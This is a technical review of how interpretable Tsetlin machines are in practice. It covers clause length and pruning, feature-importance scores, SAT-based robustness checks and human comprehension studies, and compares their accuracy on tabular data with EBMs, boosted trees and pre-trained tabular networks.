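A person who can read one clause of a Tsetlin machine may still be unable to follow a decision that depends on hundreds of them. Even someone who can follow single decisions may not understand the whole model, and so be unable to predict how it will treat new cases or to correct it. How much a person needs to understand depends on their purpose. A refused loan applicant wants to follow one decision, an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know what the whole model does, and an engineer must be able to fix it.

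### From two literals to 20,000 clauses

Thambawita and colleagues trained a machine on the noisy XOR problem and had their library print two of its clauses:

- IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1
- IF x1 AND NOT x0 THEN 1

Together these clauses are the rule that generated the data. Anyone who reads them can predict the right answer for a new example and see that the other ten features don't matter.

Clauses learned from text are much harder to use. *Pruning Literals for Highly Efficient Explainability at Word Level* (Yadav, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) includes one from a machine trained on restaurant reviews. The clause votes for "positive" and requires the words "BBQ", "good" and "food". As printed, it also requires 49 other words to be absent. Some of these, such as "rude" and "terrible", are plausible signs of a bad review, but the list also includes "garlic", "patio", "phone" and "neighborhood".

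The bandit learners of Seraj and colleagues produced rules that contain no words. One rule for recommending an article is true if x4 is false or if a long conjunction involving almost every feature from x1 to x21 is true. Each feature is one bit of a number obtained by factorising data on users' clicks, so even a patient reader couldn't tell what the rule is about.

The film-review model in the six-library comparison has 20,000 clauses, which would take about 56 hours to read at ten seconds each. A person could inspect any of the clauses, but nobody could learn what the model does by reading them all.

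### Why a vote is harder to follow than a rule

To make their clauses easier to read, Seraj and colleagues joined the clauses for each arm with OR. Part of the result for the Iris flowers looks like this:

| Arm | The formula is true if any of these holds (longer conjunctions left out) |
|---|---|
| 1 | x3, x10, x14, x15 |
| 2 | NOT x1, x8, NOT x9, x12, NOT x13, NOT x14, x16 |
| 3 | NOT x10, NOT x11, NOT x15 |

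A flower with x8 and x14 true and x10 false satisfies all three formulas, so a reader can't tell from them which arm the learner would pick. The learner picks an arm by counting votes, and the OR discards the counts.

To trace how the model reached a decision, a reader has to list the clauses that fired for each class, with their weights. That list can be long. In the film-review model, training aims for a margin of 8,000 weighted votes. Working out what would have changed the outcome is even harder. Changing one feature can stop some clauses on both sides from firing and make others fire, so the reader has to redo the whole count. A computer can do this instantly, but the reader then relies on a program's report about the model.

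### Reasons that consist of missing words

Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines*, illustrate sentiment clauses with a toy example:

| Clause | Vote |
|---|---|
| truly AND NOT depressive AND NOT long AND NOT worst | positive |
| NOT boring AND NOT worst AND NOT long AND NOT pretentious | positive |
| NOT excellent AND NOT good AND NOT like | negative |
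| NOT friendly AND NOT charming AND NOT fascinating | negative |

A review that calls a serial "truly, friendly, charming, and cordial" triggers both positive clauses. It also triggers the first negative clause, because it doesn't contain "excellent", "good" or "like". The total is +1, so the machine labels the review positive.

Three of the four clauses contain only negations, so they would fire even on a blank page. A clause like this is true of the text, but few people would accept it as a reason for an opinion about a film. It also doesn't identify any words in the review that a reader could point to.

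Long lists of negations can harm accuracy too. If a clause forbids 49 words and each appears independently in 1% of reviews, 61% of reviews contain none of them. If the reviews are longer and each word appears in 2% of them, that figure drops to 37%, and the clause misses many reviews it should match. This may be why the plain machine that Yadav and colleagues tested did worse on longer reviews. It correctly classified 93.3% of the 50-word test reviews, 87.6% of the 100-word ones and 82.7% of the 200-word ones.

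One remedy is to forbid negations, as Gao and colleagues do when their machine learns keywords. The machine then has to handle exceptions with clauses that vote against a class. This makes each clause easier to read, but the reader has to rely more on the total vote across clauses.

### Another run, different clauses

Training involves chance at several points, and many sets of clauses fit the same data about equally well. Przybysz and colleagues trained two machines on film reviews with identical settings. Both classified 82.53% of the test reviews correctly, and their clauses averaged 173 and 175 literals. A logic solver showed that the two machines nevertheless classify some inputs differently.

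In practice they disagreed on only one of 100 test reviews. The solver then searched for small changes that would make them disagree. When it could add or remove one word, it reached an answer within five minutes for 74 reviews and found a disagreement in four. When it could change three words, it reached an answer for 60 and found a disagreement in 20.

Rare classes are less stable. Shende and colleagues ran the standard machine ten times on celebrity photographs, and its F1 score for baldness had a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Because each run produces different clauses, they averaged their interpretations over all ten. The average is steadier, but it doesn't describe any single machine that somebody might deploy.

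A clause is therefore reliable evidence about the machine that contains it, but much weaker evidence about the world. A lender that retrained its model every month could refuse two identical applicants for different stated reasons, and each explanation would accurately describe the model that made the decision.

### Shorter clauses

Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues (2023), in *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size*, let the user limit clause length by changing one condition in Type I feedback. Normally, a clause that fires gains literals that are true of the example. With the change, if the clause already exceeds the limit, the machine treats it as if it had not fired, so it starts to lose literals. Type II feedback can still push a clause over the limit, but usually not for long.

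The table gives accuracy for several limits, with the average number of literals per clause in brackets. Each accuracy is the highest reached in the worst of five runs.

| Dataset | Limit 1 | Limit 8 | Limit 64 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 81.58% (1.1) | 82.01% (1.4) | 87.73% (4.1) | 84.23% (27.0) |
| TREC questions | 91.8% (1.1) | 90.2% (1.1) | 90.6% (1.2) | 85.8% (96.2) |
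| MNIST, flat | 92.09% (1.0) | 98.40% (5.8) | 98.33% (33.0) | 98.32% (47.7) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 40.94% (18.6) | 99.22% (7.1) | 99.30% (34.2) | 99.28% (40.3) |
| Photographs, animal or vehicle | 69.82% (30.8) | 91.21% (6.8) | 94.24% (34.1) | 94.18% (60.4) |
| Winner of a Hex position | 67.59% (2.7) | 79.49% (4.2) | 82.17% (10.2) | 81.43% (13.8) |

On both text datasets, a suitable limit on clause length raised accuracy while removing most of the literals. On flat MNIST, a limit of 8 did not reduce accuracy. On photographs and board positions, which need more detail, the same limit lowered accuracy by two or three points. Too strict a limit can also make clauses longer. With a limit of 1, the convolutional clauses became longer than with a limit of 8, because such short clauses kept matching the wrong images and Type II feedback kept adding literals to them.

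Short clauses explain the TREC result. They average 1.1 literals, so if none is empty, about nine in ten consist of a single literal. Such a machine is easy to read because it hardly uses AND. It is nearly a list of words with points attached, much like a linear classifier.

A model with short clauses can still be long, and the machine for TREC has 8,000 of them. Using fewer clauses can also make each one shorter. On MNIST, with no limit on clause length, going from 8,000 clauses to 250 cut the average length from 47.7 literals to 4.0 and lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 97.0%.

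Integer weights also shorten the model. On the bankruptcy records, Abeyrathna and colleagues (2020) needed 3,622 literals for their best result with a plain machine and 379 with integer weights, at about the same accuracy. In one integer-weighted machine with ten clauses, the votes amounted to a single rule that predicts bankruptcy if competitiveness is negative.

However, very small machines of this kind are even less reliable than plain ones. Over 50 runs, they averaged 65% accuracy with two clauses and 81% with ten. With 100 clauses, they reached 99.6% and used 148 literals.

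Pruning works on a machine that has already learned its clauses. Yadav and colleagues counted how often each literal appeared across all the clauses and deleted the rarest ones, on the theory that they had got in by chance. In the barbecue clause, "garlic" and "patio" disappeared and "rude" and "terrible" stayed. The effect on accuracy depended on the length of the reviews:

| Test reviews | Plain machine | Rarest 20% pruned | Rarest 30% pruned | BERT |
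|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 93.33% | 88.33% | 85.00% | 96.88% |
| 100 words | 87.57% | 89.56% | 89.34% | 96.56% |
| 200 words | 82.66% | 89.60% | 91.53% | 93.48% |

Yadav and colleagues call pruning 20% to 30% satisfactory, but on short reviews it lowered performance by five to eight points. They also concede that some clauses remain too long to understand even after losing more than half their literals. As printed, one pruned clause requires both "slow" and "NOT slow", so it could never fire. Perhaps the program treated "slow" and "slow." as different words, which would also mislead a reader.

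### Summaries of the clauses

Other remedies summarise the clauses without changing them. One is frequent-itemset mining, which was developed to find products that shoppers often buy together and here finds literals that often occur together in clauses. If "slow" and "ridiculous" occur together in 300 clauses, each with a different set of negated words, the method reports the pair and omits the negated words. Saha, Granmo and Goodwin applied it to sentiment analysis in *Mining Interpretable Rules for Sentiment and Semantic Relation Analysis Using Tsetlin Machines* (2020), and found that the mined patterns agreed with word lists and rules that experts had verified.

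The summary doesn't reduce accuracy, since the machine still uses its original clauses. But the summary omits rare combinations and the vote, so a reader can't use it to work out a particular decision. Agreement with experts makes the patterns plausible but doesn't show how much of the machine's behaviour they explain.

Importance scores reduce the clauses further, to one or two numbers per feature. *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines* (2020) scores a feature by how many positive clauses include it, and scores its negation separately. *A Comparison Between Tsetlin Machines and Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses similar counts to identify the most important features in a recommender system.

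Such scores can reveal mistakes. For film reviews, Shende and colleagues scored each word from −1 to 1. Under standard training, the name "greene" got the highest possible score, twice that of "wonderfully", and the name "wayans" counted more heavily against a film than "worst". The machine had apparently learned whose films the training reviewers liked. Training with an explicit loss function lowered the score for "greene" to 0.46, made "worst" far more important than "wayans", and raised accuracy from 85.5% to 88.6%. Their maps for celebrity photographs showed a similar problem, with the standard machine using the face area to detect neckties.

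However, the scores lose information about how features combine. A machine that has learned XOR has two clauses for the class, "x1 AND NOT x2" and "NOT x1 AND x2", and two against it, "x1 AND x2" and "NOT x1 AND NOT x2". Each feature appears equally often in plain and negated form. Shende and colleagues subtract the negated contribution from the plain one, so both features score zero, as an irrelevant feature would, even though x1 and x2 together determine every answer.

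An importance score approximates the model, so Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation applies to it. But it has an advantage over a heat map of a neural network, because a reader who doubts a score can look up the clauses that produced it.

Feature selection limits what the machine can learn in the first place. Shende and colleagues kept the 12,000 words and word pairs most strongly associated with the label for film reviews, and 2,000 words for news articles. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* (2025) notes that nobody had studied the subject systematically for these machines. Selection makes clauses shorter and keeps odd words out of them, but it can also remove features the machine needs. In XOR, neither x1 nor x2 predicts the label by itself, so a test that looks at one feature at a time could discard both and leave the machine no more accurate than chance.

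### Twenty clauses with up to 24,000 literals

The fuzzy machine, which lets a clause vote even when some of its literals are false, can work with few clauses, but they may be long. Hnilov's smallest Fashion-MNIST model has only two clauses for each of the ten classes, and each clause can hold about 1,200 literals. Hnilov also set the number of literals that may be false to 1,200, so a clause's vote is the number of its literals that are true.

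A strict clause votes only if all its literals are true, so a reader who finds one false literal knows that the clause didn't vote. In this fuzzy clause, no single literal is required, and each false one removes one vote out of as many as 1,200. The literals refer to the outputs of edge detectors at particular places in the picture, so a reader learns little from reading them one at a time and might learn more from a drawing of the whole clause.

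Partial matching can help readers when the list is short. Hnilov's two film-review checklists are much easier to take in than 20,000 strict clauses, and people already use similar point scores, for example to assess medical risk.

### Experiments with readers

Nobody appears to have published a study in which people read a Tsetlin machine's clauses and then answer questions about the model. Sharma et al. and Seraj et al. both say that short, flat AND-rules suit human readers, and both cite a 1991 paper on human reasoning. That paper can't show that people understand Tsetlin machines, because it appeared 27 years before the first one.

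Two experiments come close to testing whether people can read the clauses. In one, Yadav and colleagues compared the words that crowd workers had marked as important in restaurant reviews with the words that mattered to several models. For 50-word reviews, the similarity to the human marks was 0.65 to 0.67 for BERT, 0.69 to 0.72 for a plain Tsetlin machine, and 0.73 to 0.75 for a Tsetlin machine with 40% of its literals pruned. The similarity between two people's marks was 0.75 to 0.77.

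The workers never saw a clause, so this measures whether machines and people mark the same words. The measure can also give high scores to models that mark very few words. If a person marks 20 words out of 200, a map with no marks agrees on the other 180 and scores 0.9. That may be why the pruned machine matched some people's marks on 200-word reviews better than other people did.

In the other experiment, Abeyrathna and colleagues (2023) had a machine sort images of the digits 0 and 1 without labels, and a person judged whether its clauses, drawn as pictures, were recognisable. Without a limit on clause length, 87% of the positive clauses and 34% of the negative ones were recognisable. With a limit of 1,200 literals, 89% and 39% were. These gains are smaller than the variation between runs, and stricter limits brought no gain. Recognising a picture of a zero is also much easier than predicting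 what the machine will do with a badly written zero.

There is better evidence about other rule-based models. In *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016), Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec tested how well 47 students understood a set of independent if-then rules and an ordered list in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones don't. Students with the independent rules answered 97% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 82% for the list. When students described a class in their own words, 81% of the descriptions based on the independent rules were right, compared with 17% for the list.

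This supports the idea that unordered rules are easier to read. But the method that produced those rules was built to keep them few, short and largely free of overlap, whereas the clauses of a Tsetlin machine overlap by design.

A model's layout also affects how easily people can read it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues gave 51 students the same kind of model as a table, a tree or a list of rules. The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables.

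In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited about 150 people online for each experiment and varied the complexity of the rule sets, the largest of which had about ten lines. Longer rule sets slowed people down, and rules that introduced new intermediate concepts slowed them down more. People found it hardest to say whether a change to the input would change the answer, which is what a refused applicant would most like to know.

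People who can read a model may still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used two or eight features, and only some of them could see its workings. Those who saw the workings of a two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, apparently because there was too much information to take in.

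For *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models* (2020), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim collected about 3,000 plausibility judgements and found no strong preference for shorter rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. A longer rule can sound more convincing without helping anyone predict what the model will do, so asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it.

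Together, these studies make it likely that people could use a Tsetlin machine with ten short clauses about familiar facts. None of them tested hundreds of overlapping rules that vote, and the slowdown at ten lines gives little reason to expect that people could use that many.

### Lipton's objection

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that no type of model is interpretable merely because of its form. A linear model with thousands of features, a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a small neural network. He distinguished several meanings of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each part, including each input, has its own meaning.

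The film-review machine clearly fails the first test. It partly passes the second, since each clause is a definite statement about words. The article recommender fails both, because nobody can say what x10 means.

One reply is that people seldom need to simulate a whole model. *Definitions, Methods, and Applications in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) calls a model *modular* if a person can interpret meaningful portions of it independently. On this view, 20,000 clauses could be like a large legal code, which is useful even though no lawyer knows all of it, because a lawyer can usually find the few provisions that settle a case. But every firing clause in a Tsetlin machine contributes to the result, so the comparison works only if a handful of clauses account for most of it. Published examples rarely report whether they do.

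Rudin's examples suggest accepting the objection instead and building only small models. A person can easily work through her three-rule list for predicting arrest by hand. Length limits and integer weights make Tsetlin machines smaller, and on simple tables like the bankruptcy records, the machines are small enough to work through in the same way. Lipton's objection still holds for most of the machines with the best benchmark scores, including the image composite with at least 1.4 million clauses.

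### Letting a solver check the machine

Software can answer some questions about a machine that is too large to read. Because clauses are logical formulas, Przybysz and colleagues could translate an entire trained machine into one large formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that make a formula true.

To test whether small changes to an input can alter the output, the formula states three things together:

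1. The new input differs from the original in at most k features.
2. The clauses and the vote work as they do in the trained machine.
3. The new output differs from the original one.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all three, they are a counterexample. If it proves that there are none, no change of up to k features can alter the output. For the influenza patient with a fever but no rash, and k = 1, the solver would return "add a rash".

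Przybysz and colleagues tested 200 images of digits, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. They checked the yes/no machine for each digit separately, so a change in one machine's output doesn't always change the final choice among the ten digits.

| Pixels that may change | 500 clauses per digit | 1,000 clauses | 2,000 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 solved, 171 proved safe | 200 solved, 184 safe | 200 solved, 184 safe |
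| 3 | 162 solved, 45 safe | 57 solved, 29 safe | 7 solved, 5 safe |
| 5 | 124 solved, 0 safe | 12 solved, 0 safe | none solved |

With one changed pixel there are only 784 possibilities, and the solver needed an average of 14 seconds even for the largest machine. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to change five pixels. The zeros in the last row don't mean that every image was vulnerable, because finding one counterexample is usually much quicker than proving that none exists, and the unsolved images could have been either vulnerable or robust.

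The largest machine here has the same number of clauses, T and s as the flat MNIST machine in the six-library comparison. This is an ordinary benchmark size, and verification at this size was too slow for all but very small changes.

The results for film reviews are easier to interpret, and no one could have found them by reading clauses. For a machine with 1,000 clauses and s = 2, the solver proved that 56 of 100 correctly classified reviews would keep their label whichever single vocabulary word someone added or removed. For the other 44, it found one such change that reversed the label. For a machine with s = 20 and longer clauses, it proved only 36 of the 98 solved reviews safe.

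Solvers can check some neural networks in the same way. Using images of digits with photographic backgrounds, Przybysz and colleagues compared their results with published ones for a binarised network, whose weights and signals take only two values. With one changed pixel, the solver proved 72.5% of the solved images safe for the Tsetlin machine and 72.3% for the network. With three changed pixels, it proved 12% and 19% safe, respectively. The Tsetlin machine was more accurate, at 82% compared with 70%, but neither model was clearly easier to verify, and the tests ran on different hardware.

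## Comparisons with other models on tabular records

Decisions about credit, bail and clinical risk mostly rely on tables, with one row per person and a few dozen columns such as income, prior arrests or blood pressure. Readers already know what each column means, so they can understand a clause about it. Neural networks have also had a smaller advantage on tables than on images or text, because a model doesn't first have to learn features such as edges or phrases. A Tsetlin machine therefore has its best chance of replacing an opaque model on tables, but it also has the most competition there, since researchers designed several other kinds of readable model for them.

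### Five small tables

In their paper on integer weights, Abeyrathna and colleagues compared three Tsetlin machines with nine other models on five datasets of a few hundred records each. They trained each model on 80% of the records, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of 50 runs. The other models included XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine (EBM). XGBoost uses *boosted trees*, adding up many small decision trees that are each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The EBM adds up one curve per feature.

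| Dataset | Integer-weighted Tsetlin machine | EBM | XGBoost | Decision tree | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Balance scale | 95.3% | 100% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Breast-cancer recurrence | 60.4% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Drinking, from blood tests | 57.6% | 62.9% | 63.5% | 59.6% | 61.2% |
| Heart disease | 74.3% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
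| Mean accuracy | 77.5% | 83.8% | 81.1% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| Mean F1 | 0.777 | 0.775 | 0.728 | 0.742 | 0.770 |

The integer-weighted machine has the highest mean F1, 0.002 above the EBM, but ranks tenth of twelve on mean accuracy. The paper claims that it outperforms all the other models. The figures here come from the paper's tables; its text attributes some of the averages to the wrong models.

The two rankings differ because F1 ignores correctly classified negative cases, which favours models that often predict "yes". On the blood tests, the machine correctly classified 87% of the heavier drinkers but only 14% of the others, which is no better than guessing. Always predicting "yes" would have given an F1 of roughly 0.73, about as high as that of the best of the twelve models.

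The Tsetlin machine was better at predicting breast-cancer recurrence than its accuracy suggests. Always predicting "no recurrence" would be right about 70% of the time but would miss every patient whose cancer returned. The Tsetlin machine found 77% of these patients, and the EBM found only 28%. However, an EBM outputs a probability, so a hospital could miss fewer recurrences by lowering the threshold at which it acts.

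Abeyrathna and colleagues also chose the number of clauses for each dataset by taking the one that gave the best F1 in these same tests. The chosen numbers ranged from 2 to 500. Using ten clauses for all five datasets would have given a mean F1 of 0.71, the best for any single number. They don't say whether the other models had a similar advantage, and they left out logistic regression, the standard method for medical and credit risk.

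### Tumours, house prices and incomes

The six-library comparison by Thambawita and colleagues includes two tabular datasets. The first contains measurements of 569 breast tumours, to be classified as malignant or benign. Tsetlin machines with 800 clauses per class averaged about 97.4% over 100 random splits. The second gives house prices in California districts. For these prices, the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones, was between 0.612 and 0.622, or about $61,000.

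All six libraries train Tsetlin machines, so there are no scores for other models on the same splits. The missing scores hardly matter for the tumour dataset, because logistic regression also classifies about 97% or 98% of tumours correctly. A test set contains 114 tumours, so one more mistake lowers accuracy by almost a point. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* reports 94.7% on this dataset for a machine with 500 clauses, about three more mistakes than a score of 97%.

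The models differ much more on house prices. The Tsetlin machine clearly improves on linear regression, which has an error of about 0.73. But *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy et al., 2021) reports errors of about 0.50 for a simple neural network and 0.43 for tuned boosted trees. The Tsetlin machine's error is about 40% larger than that of boosted trees. The data splits differ, but with more than 20,000 districts, that can't explain such a wide gap.

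Tsetlin machines did worse on a census table, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In *Interpretable rule-based learning in an autonomous thermodynamic network* (2026), a standard Tsetlin machine scored 77.2%, while always answering "no" would have scored 76.1%. Gorishniy and colleagues reported about 85% for a simple neural network and 87% for boosted trees. The 2026 paper is about a physical implementation of Tsetlin machines and used the standard machine only as a reference, so a better-tuned one might do well. The feature-selection study did tune s and T, with 100 trials per dataset, but its results are also modest. It reports 72.7% on diabetes records and 77.3% on blood donors, where always answering "no" gives 65% and 76.2%, respectively.

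There are exceptions, such as predicting bladder-cancer recurrence, where *AI-Based Clinical Rule Discovery for NMIBC Recurrence through Tsetlin Machines* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.80 for a Tsetlin machine, slightly higher than XGBoost's.

### What cutting numbers into bits costs

Part of the shortfall probably comes from Booleanisation. A Tsetlin machine can't use income to distinguish two people whose incomes fall between the same two thresholds. The house-price benchmark used ten bits per feature, so latitude and longitude together divide California into at most 121 rectangles, and prices can vary greatly within one of them. Boosted trees set their thresholds during training and can place as many as necessary around Los Angeles.

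The loss can be avoided with a larger machine and more computation. *A Scheme for Continuous Input to the Tsetlin Machine* (2019) turns every distinct value in the training data into a threshold. A column with 5,000 different incomes becomes 5,000 features, and every clause needs 10,000 counters for that column alone. *Low-Power Audio Keyword Spotting using Tsetlin Machines* (2021) recommends using as few Boolean features as possible, because their number largely determines a Tsetlin machine's size and processing load.

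Many thresholds also make clauses longer. Abeyrathna and colleagues used the every-value scheme, and their heart-disease machine had 226 literals in ten clauses, nearly 23 per clause, although each patient has only 13 measurements. Many of these literals must be redundant. If a clause requires cholesterol of at most 240, also requiring at most 260 adds nothing. A program can reduce each clause to at most one interval per measurement without changing the model, and anyone who publishes clauses learned from tabular data should do this.

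Writing each number in binary is more compact. Gorji, Granmo and colleagues (2019), in *A Tsetlin Machine with Multigranular Clauses*, used five bits for each measurement of an iris flower, three for the whole number and two for the fraction, and classified up to 95.7% of the flowers correctly. But binary digits are much harder to read than thresholds. The digit worth 2 is true for lengths from 2 up to 4 and again from 6 up to 8, so a literal that uses it covers two separate ranges.

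Categorical features can also mislead a reader. For the bankruptcy records, Abeyrathna and colleagues coded the ratings average, negative and positive as 0, 1 and 2, then applied thresholds to produce bits. They interpret the bit "at most 1" as "negative", but according to their coding table it is also true of average companies. To select only negative companies, a clause also needs the literal "NOT at most 0", which looks redundant under their interpretation. Using one feature per category would avoid the problem.

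### Trees, rules and curves

**Sparse decision trees.** The reason for a decision is a single path through the tree, such as "income under $30,000? yes; more than two missed payments? yes; refuse". Ordinary trees fit noise easily and become unwieldy when there are many features, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. Newer algorithms search for the tree with the lowest error plus a fixed penalty per leaf. The method in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), by Jimmy Lin, Chudi Zhong and colleagues, discards groups of trees once it can prove that none of them beats the best tree found so far. When the search finishes, the user knows that no tree has a better score on the training data. The search takes Boolean features, so the user must choose thresholds for numeric ones, as with a Tsetlin machine. No one appears to have compared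 optimal trees with Tsetlin machines directly, but the ordinary tree in the table above was more accurate than the integer-weighted machine on four of the five datasets.

A reader of a CORELS rule list or an unordered decision set can usually stop after finding one matching rule. Published comparisons of these methods with Tsetlin machines are also missing. RuleFit, a method from 2008, is more similar to a Tsetlin machine with clause weights, because both produce a weighted vote of AND-rules. *FlagGAM* (2026) explains that RuleFit takes these rules from a collection of decision trees and fits a linear model that gives most of them a weight of zero. *FlagGAM* also describes RiskSLIM, which learns a short scorecard of whole-number points that a clerk or nurse can add up by hand.

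An EBM is an additive model that learns one curve for each feature. To score a person, a reader finds the person's value on each curve and adds the heights to a baseline. Suppose the baseline for heart disease is −1.0, an age of 60 adds 0.4, a blood pressure of 150 adds 0.3, and not smoking subtracts 0.2. The total is −0.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 38%. Training cycles through the features, adding a small tree to one curve at a time, according to *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026). In the five-table comparison, the EBM was more accurate than the integer-weighted Tsetlin machine on every table except the bankruptcy records, where both exceeded 99%.

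In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBMs had an average of 3,273 components across 40 datasets, mostly entries in lookup tables. But neighbouring entries form a curve that a person can see at a glance, and a few dozen curves are much easier to look through than thousands of separate clauses. For example, a doctor can notice that predicted risk suddenly drops at age 80 and ask why.

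An EBM's curves can't represent a drug that helps younger patients and harms older ones unless users add terms for pairs of features, which readers see as heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead lets a feature have different curves for different groups of people. On its 24 datasets, this closed about a third of the gap between purely additive models and XGBoost.

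### Networks of logic gates

Felix Petersen and colleagues showed in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) that gradient descent can also train a model made of logic gates. Each gate has two inputs, and there are 16 possible functions of two bits, including AND, OR and XOR. During training, signals can take any value between 0 and 1, and smooth formulas replace the functions. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, so inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.18 for AND and 0.74 for XOR. Each gate outputs a weighted mixture of all 16 functions, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight.

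The trained network contains only logic gates and a final count of votes for each class. An ordinary processor can evaluate a gate for 64 examples in one operation, and Petersen and colleagues classified more than a million MNIST digits a second on a single processor core. On the census income data, their network scored about 85%, the same as logistic regression. Their network also takes true/false inputs, so such inputs alone can't explain the Tsetlin machine's 77%. A convolutional version from 2024 reached 86.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.8% for the best Tsetlin composite.

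A single gate in a logic gate network is easy to read, but its inputs are usually the outputs of other gates. After six layers, one output can depend on 64 features through 63 nested functions, and the network counts thousands of such outputs. A Tsetlin machine's clause has no nesting, so a reader can check each of its conditions against the original record.

Nesting also gives the gates much of their expressive power. They can compute the parity of 20 bits with 19 XOR gates, whereas an OR of clauses needs 524,288 clauses. The comparison suggests that gradient training and nested logic raise accuracy partly by giving up what makes a clause readable.

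### The price of a readable model in 2026

For years, boosted trees were the most accurate general method for tables, but neural networks pre-trained on huge numbers of artificial tables have now overtaken them on standard tests. To make a prediction, the user gives the network the training records together with the new case, and no further training is needed. The model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million rows.

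*TabArena* (2025) is a regularly updated benchmark that ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win on about 91% of datasets. Elo measures how often a model wins but not by how much, so TabArena also reports *improvability*, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's own, averaged over datasets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, list the results for 99 methods at the end of October. This is a selection from the 38 classification datasets:

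| Model | Kind | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | pre-trained network | 1,929 | 4.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | pre-trained network | 1,845 | 9.2% |
| RealMLP | network trained on each table | 1,464 | 17.7% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| EBM | additive model | 1,302 | 22.1% |
| Random forest | many independent trees | 1,185 | 25.0% |
| Linear model | weighted sum of features | 1,070 | 32.1% |

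All the models except the two pre-trained ones are tuned, and each combines several versions of itself, which makes the model harder to interpret. A single tuned EBM scores 1,268. The list contains no Tsetlin machine, single decision tree or rule list.

For tasks with two classes, TabArena's error is based on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If the best method on a dataset has an AUC of 0.900, then at their average improvability LimiX-2 would have about 0.896, LightGBM 0.876, the EBM 0.872 and the linear model 0.853. So a lender that chose an EBM over boosted trees in 2024 gave up very little AUC. A lender that chooses an EBM over LimiX-2 now gives up about 2.4 points. Out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one good payer, the EBM would put about 24 more in the wrong order.

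Shorter models perform worse. In the 40-dataset comparison, compact rule-based models with roughly 100 components trailed EBMs and boosted trees by another 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points. Interpretable models also fall further behind when the task is to predict a number. On TabArena's 13 regression datasets, improvability is 10.6% for LightGBM, 16.4% for the EBM and 38.7% for the linear model.

Rudin observed in 2018 that most algorithms perform about equally on structured data. That still roughly holds for the methods she was writing about, but pre-trained networks outperform them by a wide margin.

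That margin may shrink in practice. TabArena mostly tests a model on records that resemble its training data, but a lender applies last year's model to this year's applicants, and a hospital may buy a model trained elsewhere. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tests on later periods and on unfamiliar groups. Prior Labs found that conventional neural networks, tuned for each table, still do best on those two kinds of test and on very large tables. Simple models also trail stronger ones by less on BeyondArena. Based on Elo scores listed by Cheng and colleagues, a linear model should beat LightGBM on about 12% of TabArena's classification datasets and 25% of BeyondArena's, though the two benchmarks use different data.

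Opaque models can also be used to build readable ones. GAMformer, a 2024 model, uses a pre-trained network to draw the curves of an additive model in a single step. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an approach that ties each prediction to particular training cases, so a doctor could look up the earlier patients behind it. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* uses a pre-trained network to choose which pairs of features an additive model should include.

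### What clauses add

A clause can combine any number of features, which an EBM's curves and heat maps can't. This would be useful if risk rose only when four particular conditions occurred together. But trees, decision sets and RuleFit can also express such combinations, and there is little evidence that Tsetlin machines are better at finding them. In the feature-selection study, the Tsetlin machine scored 68% on an artificial table built on a hierarchy of Boolean rules. It scored 44% on one built on parity and 51% on one built on interactions between features, both no better than guessing. Each table had only 500 rows for 20 features, which may be too little data for any method, and the study tested no other method.

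A Tsetlin machine's training is more distinctive. It adjusts whole-number counters after each example, so a small device could keep learning from new records without storing the old ones, whereas the search for an optimal tree or rule list needs the whole dataset. This could be useful in a wearable heart monitor, but it matters much less to a bank or a court, which can retrain a model on a server.

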